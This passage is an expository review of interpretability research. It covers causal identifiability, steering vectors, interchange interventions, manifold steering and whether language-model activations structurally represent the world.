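If we know the variables only up to a linear mixture, we can't tell r and w apart from r + w and r − w. These mixtures are uncorrelated because r and w have the same variance, and since they are jointly Gaussian, they are also independent. If we mistook them for the real variables, we would reach a third conclusion, that there is no causal relation. Training a probe on labels for rain and wetness avoids this confusion, but it still doesn't determine the direction of causation.

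Interventions can determine it. Suppose we hose down the street until w = 2, or seed the clouds until r = 2. The two models agree about what we see when we only watch, but disagree about what happens when we act:

| | Rain causes wetness | Wetness causes rain |
|---|---|---|
| Average rain when we see w = 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Average rain after we set w = 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Average wetness when we see r = 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
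| Average wetness after we set r = 2 | 1.6 | 0 |

It helps to know which variable the intervention changed. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) describes the case of unknown targets as considerably harder. To see why, suppose someone hoses the street at random, making wetness uncorrelated with rain but keeping its average and variance the same. We would see the same data if wetness caused rain and someone had taken control of the rain in the same way.

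One way to identify causal direction without interventions is to assume that the noise is not Gaussian. Suppose rain is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and wetness is rain plus noise that is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, independent of rain. The best linear prediction of rain from wetness is 0.8 times wetness, and its error is −0.2 when wetness is 1.5 and 0.6 when wetness is 0.5. This error depends on wetness, so only the arrow from rain to wetness fits a linear model with independent noise.

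A third variable can also help identify the direction of causation. Suppose street cleaning is uncorrelated with rain, but both are correlated with wetness. If wetness caused both, or came between them in a chain, rain and cleaning would normally be correlated too. So if there are no hidden common causes, rain and cleaning must both cause wetness. This inference works even when everything is linear and Gaussian, but it relies on faithfulness, the assumption that causal effects don't cancel out by coincidence. It also requires the actual variables rather than mixtures of them, since mixing changes which variables are correlated.

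These limits also apply to the linear mixture of log-probabilities that Liu and colleagues derived for next-token prediction. Their theory allows the concepts behind a text to have any causal graph without cycles, and in their simulations, linear classifiers recovered the concepts for random graphs of different densities. But if the result holds for every such graph, the linear relationship alone can't identify the correct one. For two yes-or-no concepts, any table of joint probabilities fits both r → w and w → r, because P(r)P(w | r) = P(w)P(r | w). Liu and colleagues leave it to future work to separate the mixture into probabilities for individual concepts.

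### Gaussian variables make linear recovery possible

Gaussian variables can hide the direction of causation, but in another setting they make linear recovery possible. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies LeJEPA, a method for learning from data such as video. The method trains a network to give similar representations to two views of the same thing, such as neighbouring frames, while keeping the overall distribution of representations Gaussian.

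In their theory, an unknown nonlinear process produces the data from hidden variables such as position and colour. The hidden variables are independent of one another, have the same distribution in both views, and change between views by adding noise. If they are Gaussian, each changes from z to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)η

where η is new Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two views. Suppose ρ = 0.9. A representation that is linear in z also has a correlation of 0.9 between views. One that depends on z² has a correlation of only 0.9² = 0.81, and the purely cubic part of a representation has 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. Every nonlinear part makes the views less similar, so the best representation is linear. Klindt and colleagues prove that it equals the list of hidden variables up to a rotation or reflection. It is therefore an isometry.

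They also prove the converse, that among worlds that meet their assumptions, the Gaussian is the only distribution of hidden variables for which the best representation is always linear. With other distributions, the most predictable function of a hidden variable still increases with it, but not linearly, so it preserves order but not spacing. In simulations with Gaussian variables, the method recovered up to 1,024 of them with an R² above 0.999. The network's architecture matched the process that scrambled the variables, which made recovery easier than it would be with real data.

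This result would not tell us whether rain causes wetness. The theorem assumes independent hidden variables, so it doesn't apply directly to r and w, but it could apply to the independent sources u₁ and u₂. The sources in the reversed model are

v₁ = 0.8u₁ + 0.6u₂
v₂ = 0.6u₁ − 0.8u₂

which is a reflection of u₁ and u₂. A method that recovers the sources only up to a rotation or reflection therefore can't choose between the two arrows. Some uses don't require this choice. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning in the learned representation is as good as planning with the true variables, as long as the costs don't change under rotation and the planner knows how actions affect the representation.

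The theorem also doesn't directly apply to language models, because they learn by predicting tokens instead of matching two views, and their training doesn't force their activations to be Gaussian.

### What happens when researchers change an encoded cause?

A direct test would change how a language model represents a variable, then check the model's answers about that variable's causes and effects. Suppose clouds cause rain and rain causes wet streets. If the encoding preserves these relations, steering the model towards rain as an intervention should change its answers about wet streets but not about clouds.

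Steering vectors make it difficult to test whether an encoding preserves causal relations, because causes and effects occur together in the training examples. Suppose a model stores clouds, rain and wetness along three orthogonal directions, with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours in the chain. Subtracting the average activation for texts with rain at −1 from the average for texts with rain at 1 gives the vector (1.6, 2, 1.6). Adding this vector directly changes all three variables, so answers about wet streets would change even if the model did not represent any causal relation between rain and wetness. Since probes can also rely on correlated properties, *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) checks interventions with separate probes, trained on data in which the target property is independent of the correlated one.

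The correct answer about clouds is also unclear. Someone who reads that it is raining will reasonably infer that there are clouds. If steering acts like an extra sentence about rain, a change in the model's answer about clouds would be a correct inference, not a causal mistake. A good test would establish beforehand that the sky was clear, or describe the rain as artificial.

Most of the closest tests concern emotions. According to appraisal theory in psychology, emotions depend on how people evaluate an event, for example whether it is pleasant and who is responsible. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) steered such appraisals in Llama 3.2 1B. Changing pleasantness together with another person's responsibility at layer 9 made the model predict pride instead of joy, as expected under the theory. Interventions in the final layers did not work,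 and the paper attributes this to the concepts being orthogonal there.

*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering two supposed causes of jealousy, relevance and superiority, changed the model's jealousy predictions in the expected direction. Steering the day of the week had little effect, so the changes weren't just a result of disturbing the model. The results fit the theory's causal order, but they concern only the effects of the steered variable. They don't establish that the model's beliefs about earlier events stay the same, or that the effect comes from the supposed cause rather than from something correlated with it in the steering vector.

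A model can also predict emotions well without responding correctly to changes in their causes. *CAREBench* (2026) compared how interventions on appraisals changed models' and humans' emotion ratings. Llama predicted negative emotions reasonably well, but its ratings followed the human changes less closely than Claude's, GPT's and Qwen's did. The comparison tests only models' answers, so it can't show how they encode the causal relations. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) adds that steering can change an answer without changing the variable that later computation uses.

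In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 Medium and learned a directed graph of dependencies among the features. On three reasoning benchmarks, interventions chosen with the graph scored 5.65 on their measure of downstream effects, compared with 1.03 for random ones. This suggests that the graph identifies influential features. But the measure increases with the size of the effects, whether or not they match the world, and a feature could have large effects even if some of the graph's arrows were backwards.

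The strongest evidence for an encoded causal model comes from an artificial task. In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) trained a transformer on text about linear-Gaussian causal models like the one for rain. For some of these models, the training text included the results of interventions but no counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different. The transformer could still answer counterfactual questions about those models. Butkus and Kriegeskorte also decoded the causal model from the residual stream, and editing it there changed the transformer's output predictably.

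Butkus and Kriegeskorte knew the true causal model in this experiment, and the training text contained the interventions needed to identify it. They edited the encoded causal model itself, whereas the emotion studies changed the value of one cause. A language model could store "rain causes wetness" as a feature separate from the directions for rain and wetness, so the angle between those two directions would not reveal it. Ordinary text also describes interventions, such as cloud seeding and street cleaning, so large language models can learn from more than passive correlations. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's results show that next-token prediction can produce an encoded causal model under favourable conditions. They don't establish that models trained on ordinary text have one for the weather.

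## Does the model use the structure that its encodings preserve?

A successful probe doesn't show that a model uses a feature, because later layers may not use the information the probe detects. Researchers therefore have to change the feature inside the model and see whether the output changes as expected.

A model can use a feature without using the structure of its encoding. Suppose a model encodes the days of the week on a circle, but its later layers treat each day as a separate case, with one rule for Monday and another for Tuesday. Changing Monday to Tuesday would change the answer, so the model uses the day. But its computation wouldn't depend on Monday being closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. The model uses the circle only if some later operation depends on the distances or angles between the encodings.

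### Swapping part of an activation

When researchers steer a model, they choose the length of the added vector, so the resulting activation may be unlike any that text produces. An interchange intervention instead takes the new value from a second input. Researchers run the model on both inputs, copy part of the second input's activation into the first's, and finish the first run. They also write down an algorithm that the model might be following and work out what the algorithm would return if one of its variables took its value from the second input.

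For example, suppose a network receives two pairs of objects and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. It could check each pair and then compare the two results. Suppose both pairs match in one input, so the answer is "yes", but the first pair doesn't match in a second input. If the network works this way, copying the result of the first pair's check from the second input to the first should change the answer to "no".

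The part to copy may not line up with individual coordinates. Suppose a model stores two variables, a and b, as (a + b, a − b). The first input has a = 1 and b = 0, which gives (1, 1), and the second has a = 0 and b = 1, which gives (1, −1). Changing only a in the first input to its value in the second should give (0, 0). Copying the first coordinate from the second input changes nothing, and copying the second coordinate changes both variables. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, a lies along (1, 1) and b along (1, −1), and copying the component along (1, 1) gives (0, 0).

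Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed distributed alignment search, a method for learning this rotation. It rotates both activations, swaps a fixed number of the new coordinates, rotates the result back, and compares the network's output with the algorithm's. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to bring the two outputs closer. The final score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

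### What if the map can be anything?

Matching a network to an algorithm doesn't require the map between them to be a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions. The inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must have different activations at every layer, each possible output must be reachable from some activation at every layer, and the network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

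These assumptions suggest how such a map can work. If every input has its own activation, the map can recover the input from the activation and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After the swap, it can output an activation that makes the rest of the network produce the algorithm's answer. The match is then perfect, but the map has done the computation that the researchers attribute to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

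They also trained such maps. On the task with two pairs, rotations matched the algorithm much less well in the third layer of a small network than in the earlier ones. With a flexible nonlinear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The nonlinear map even reached more than 80 percent accuracy on a network with random weights, which had never learned the task.

The results were similar for language models. In sentences such as "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". Sutter and colleagues matched Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters to an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, although the two smallest models never learned the task. The match was perfect at every size when the models had random weights.

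In one of their further experiments, the nonlinear map's accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The map had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general variable. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, so testing on inputs that differ substantially from the training examples can expose some of the useless maps.

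### Is a linear map evidence or an assumption?

Restricting the map to rotations avoids the theorem, but it assumes that the network encodes its features linearly. If a network uses a feature that no linear map can isolate, as the small recurrent networks with an onion code do, distributed alignment search will fail to find it. The largest group of papers in Lee and colleagues' survey uses the linear representation hypothesis in this way, to justify linear tools. The features those tools find can't count as evidence that every feature is linear.

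A successful match under the restriction is still evidence about the feature tested, because it could have failed. In the largest Pythia model, the score for linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this pattern means the model really encodes the variable linearly, but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that the linear map, a rotation, sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even this restricted map may partly learn the task.

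How much a rotation can learn depends on the number of coordinates swapped. A rotation of 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers, but if we swap only one coordinate, only one direction matters, and that direction has 4,095 adjustable numbers. A match that needs few coordinates is therefore more convincing than one that needs many, especially if it also works on new names and fails on an untrained network. The evidence for linearity comes from these comparisons, because the score alone could reflect the rotation's flexibility.

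### Straight and curved paths

*Manifold steering* instead restricts activations to stay close to those that the model produces naturally. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* tested this in Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. The researchers averaged the layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then did the same with the model's output probabilities. The two curves let them compare distances between activations with distances between outputs.

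They measured the distance between two output distributions p and q as

(1/√2) × ‖√p − √q‖

which is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they don't overlap. For each pair of answers, they compared the length of the path along the activation curve with the length along the output curve. A constant ratio would make the two curves isometric up to a change of unit. This is a relation between activations and outputs, and doesn't by itself involve distances in the world.

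They also steered the model from one answer to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the activation curve. At each step, they measured how far the output distribution was from the nearest point on the output curve. The sum of these distances, which they call energy, is lower when the outputs resemble ones that the model gives without steering.

| Task | Correlation, path along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Energy, curved steering | Energy, straight steering |
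|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Curved steering moved the probability through the intermediate answers in order. Straight steering often moved it directly between answers that weren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any single answer.

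In a simple model that helps explain this, each day is a point on a circle of radius 1, and its score is 5 times the dot product of its point with the activation. Halfway from Monday to Thursday along the circle, Tuesday and Wednesday each get a probability of 48 percent. Halfway along the straight line, they get 29 percent each, Monday and Thursday get 14 percent each, and the other three days share the rest. The probability is more spread out on the straight line because the activation is close to the centre of the circle. If the days are orthogonal instead, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is closer to those two than to any other day, so the probability moves directly from Monday to Thursday.

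This second case also shows why the high correlations along the curves don't show that the activations encode an order: the researchers used the known order to fit the curves. Suppose the 26 letters of the alphabet had orthogonal directions, with no order among them, and the model always answered with near certainty. If we joined the letters in alphabetical order, every step would have the same length in both spaces, so path lengths would correlate almost perfectly. Steering along this path would pass through each letter's natural activation and produce natural outputs there, while steering in a straight line would make the output jump from the first letter to the last.

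The straight-line correlations are more informative on this point, because orthogonal letters would all be equally far apart and their straight-line distances couldn't track the order. Days close together in the week also tend to be close in activation space (correlation 0.89), but the correlation of 0.36 for ages is much weaker evidence of the same pattern.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activation curve accounted for 77 percent of the variation in the path they found, compared with 42 percent for a straight path. The figures were similar for months and letters, but only 47 and 24 percent for ages. The search used only 32 of the leading principal components of the natural activations, so it couldn't find very different solutions outside those components.

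A more convincing test used a layout that existed only in the prompt. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to a 5 × 5 grid and showed the model a long random walk over neighbouring squares. They fitted a surface to the model's activations. Steering along one of the surface's coordinates moved the model's predictions up or down the grid while leaving the horizontal position almost unchanged. The usual meanings of the words can't explain this, so the model must have learned the layout from the walk.

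Another test, on a model that predicts the next video frame of a simulated car, is harder to interpret. Path lengths correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. But the model doesn't output probabilities for the car's position, so the researchers calculated them from distances between activations, which guaranteed some agreement.

Raphael Sarfati and colleagues (2026) studied belief manifolds, the curves or surfaces that a model's activations trace as its estimate of something it has to infer changes. They gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, so that predicting the next number required estimating the distribution's mean and spread. Steering the activations in a straight line from one mean to another also widened the predicted spread. Steering along the curve of activations changed the mean while keeping the spread fairly steady.

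A prediction can have the right average and still be unnatural. For example, an equal mixture of two bell curves with means of 300 and 500, each with a standard deviation of 50, has a mean of 400 but a standard deviation of 112. *Manifold Steering* suggests that uncontrolled changes of this kind could explain why linear steering sometimes produces incoherent text.

These experiments show that activations off the natural curve can produce unnatural outputs. They provide less evidence about whether the model computes with distances along the curve, because layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, and in every task the researchers steered the answer itself, not an intermediate quantity that the model needed to calculate something else.

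### Counting characters in a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found an intermediate quantity of this kind in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In text with a fixed line width, the model can predict where each line ends. To do this, it has to count the characters in the line so far, compare this count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. But its input tokens aren't labeled with their character counts.

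A linear probe applied after the first layer recovered the character count with an R² of 0.985, but the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve rather than along one direction. Six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variance. Removing those dimensions greatly increased the model's errors at line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. Replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count, within those dimensions, also changed whether the model predicted a line break.

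Attention heads compare the count with the line width. They multiply activations by query and key matrices before taking dot products. Before this multiplication, the directions for counts and widths are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. In the heads that detect the end of a line, the matrices rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which raises the highest cosine similarity to close to 1.

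A circle shows why this works. Suppose 100 characters make one full turn, and the head rotates the widths back by 5 characters. The dot product is then the cosine of 3.6 degrees times the number of characters left minus 5. The table compares this with multiplying the count and the width directly, as a head could if each lay along a single line:

| Line width | Count so far | Characters left | Product of count and width | Dot product on the circle |
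|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 2,250 | 1 |
| 80 | 50 | 30 | 4,000 | 0 |
| 80 | 75 | 5 | 6,000 | 1 |

The circle gives the same result whenever the same number of characters is left. With straight encodings, the score for a given width would be a linear function of the count, even if constants were added to the count or the width, so it couldn't peak five characters before the end.

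The peak on a single circle is broad, since the dot product is still 0.95 when no characters are left. The extra bends in the model's curve help it distinguish nearby counts. The model also combines several heads with different offsets. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the combined output of three heads separates them.

Near its end, the model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word in nearly orthogonal subspaces. If we write these as (r, 0) and (0, w), their sum is (r, w), and the word fits when r − w ≥ 0. A single linear boundary can therefore separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary fitted to average activations had an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

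Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to find inputs that disrupt the count. Some of the relevant heads normally attend to the previous line break, but they also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and those that drew more attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

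This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the structure than the probe's success is. The heads' dot products depend on the gap between two encodings, and predicting the line break requires that gap. The study leaves some things unexplained, such as how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. The task also has a known answer at every token, and the researchers at first made little progress with probes because they were looking for the wrong quantities.

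### When steering fails

Steering works much less reliably for many other features. *Manifold Steering* cites evaluations, including *Steering off Course* (Da Silva and colleagues, 2025), which found that steering made text less fluent and outputs less varied, and changed behaviour in unintended ways. Success also varies by concept, as it did when Sakata and colleagues changed the parent categories of places and research topics. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) in which adding a vector taken from the step between "Poland" and "Warsaw" often moved other countries towards their capitals, but had no effect in 37 percent of cases.

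A failure could mean that the concept has no linear encoding, but there are several other explanations, which call for different tests:

| Possible cause | A test that could help |
|---|---|
| The vector is a poor estimate or includes correlated features | Compute it again from different, balanced examples |
| The model doesn't use the activation at that token and layer | Replace the whole activation with one from another input |
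| The vector is too long or too short | Repeat the test at different strengths |
| The encoding is curved | Compare a straight path with one through natural activations |
| The direction changes meaning with context | Estimate it separately in each context |

The second test is especially useful for interpreting a steering vector's failure. If replacing the whole activation has no effect, the vector's failure at the same location is not evidence about whether the encoding is linear. If the replacement works but the vector doesn't, the activation contains the information and the vector has missed some of it.

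*Manifold Steering* attributes the problems of linear steering to curved encodings. Its results on language tasks support this for days, letters and similar concepts, but the tasks leave out concepts that people often want to steer, such as refusal or flattery. Those concepts have no agreed order through which to draw a curve, and a straight direction might be right for some of them. The paper cites Bigelow and colleagues (2025), who found that steering linearly encoded concepts increased log-probability almost linearly, as the softmax formula predicts at the last layer.

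### Does a matching structure represent the world?

Many philosophers think that matching a structure is not enough to represent it, because matches are so common. On this view, the distances between a model's activations could match distances on a map without the activations representing the map. Williams gives the example of neurons that differ slightly in colour. Their colours might happen to match some pattern in the environment, but the brain's processing doesn't respond to the colours of its neurons, so the colours don't represent the pattern.

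Williams therefore proposes two tests. The first is whether later processing depends on the relation between the activations, and not only on individual activations. The second is whether the system succeeds at its task because this relation matches something in the world. For example, distances in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies.

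Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, applies a standard like the first test to transformers. Attention heads compute dot products between activations, so they can use relations that would otherwise only be implicit. A recurrent network compresses its input into one state and, in Mallory's view, has no comparable operation. Mallory adds that an orderly arrangement can be useful even if nothing computes with it. If noise shifts Monday's activation slightly, the model might confuse it with Tuesday, which is a smaller error than confusing it with Thursday. Mallory would call such an arrangement an analogue representation but not a structural one, because no operation uses the relations.

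The second test is difficult to apply to models that receive only text. Colours that look similar may have names that occur in similar contexts, so activations could match colours only because they match word statistics. Karkada and colleagues' circle of months, which appeared in embeddings built from word counts, raises the same problem.

Success also depends on the model's task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and almost nobody had heard. A model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", because that is what people would write. For a model further trained with rewards for true answers, "Warsaw" would be a failure. Williams concludes that training on true answers favours structures that track the world more than training on prediction alone does, although a model trained only on prediction might also develop them as a step towards predicting text.

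The two tests give different results for the cases in this section:

| Case | Does processing depend on the relation? | Does success depend on the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Characters in a line | Yes, through dot products in attention heads | Yes, but what the model tracks is a property of the text |
| Days of the week | Unclear, since the interventions mainly change which day is present | Plausible, but word statistics also follow the calendar |
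| Countries and capitals | Some evidence, since adding one vector works for many countries | Not established |
| Places on a map | Not established | Some evidence, but no comparison with word statistics |

Williams describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues (2023) used probes for latitude and longitude to move two language models' activations for cities. Moving the activations away from the correct coordinates made the models much worse at naming a city's country, while moving them closer helped only slightly. This suggests that the models use some information that lies along the probes' directions. But moving activations along a direction that separates countries would have the same effect even if the model did not use distances along it. Williams also objects that Chen and colleagues scored the models on whether their answers were true, although training had rewarded the models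 only for predicting text.

A better experiment would use cases where the facts differ from what word statistics suggest. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", although Canberra is the capital. Researchers could adjust the activations to fit either the true capitals or the word statistics, and compare how much each change improves the model's predictions. If fitting the true capitals helped more, even in predicting ordinary text, word statistics alone would be a poor explanation of the structure the model uses.
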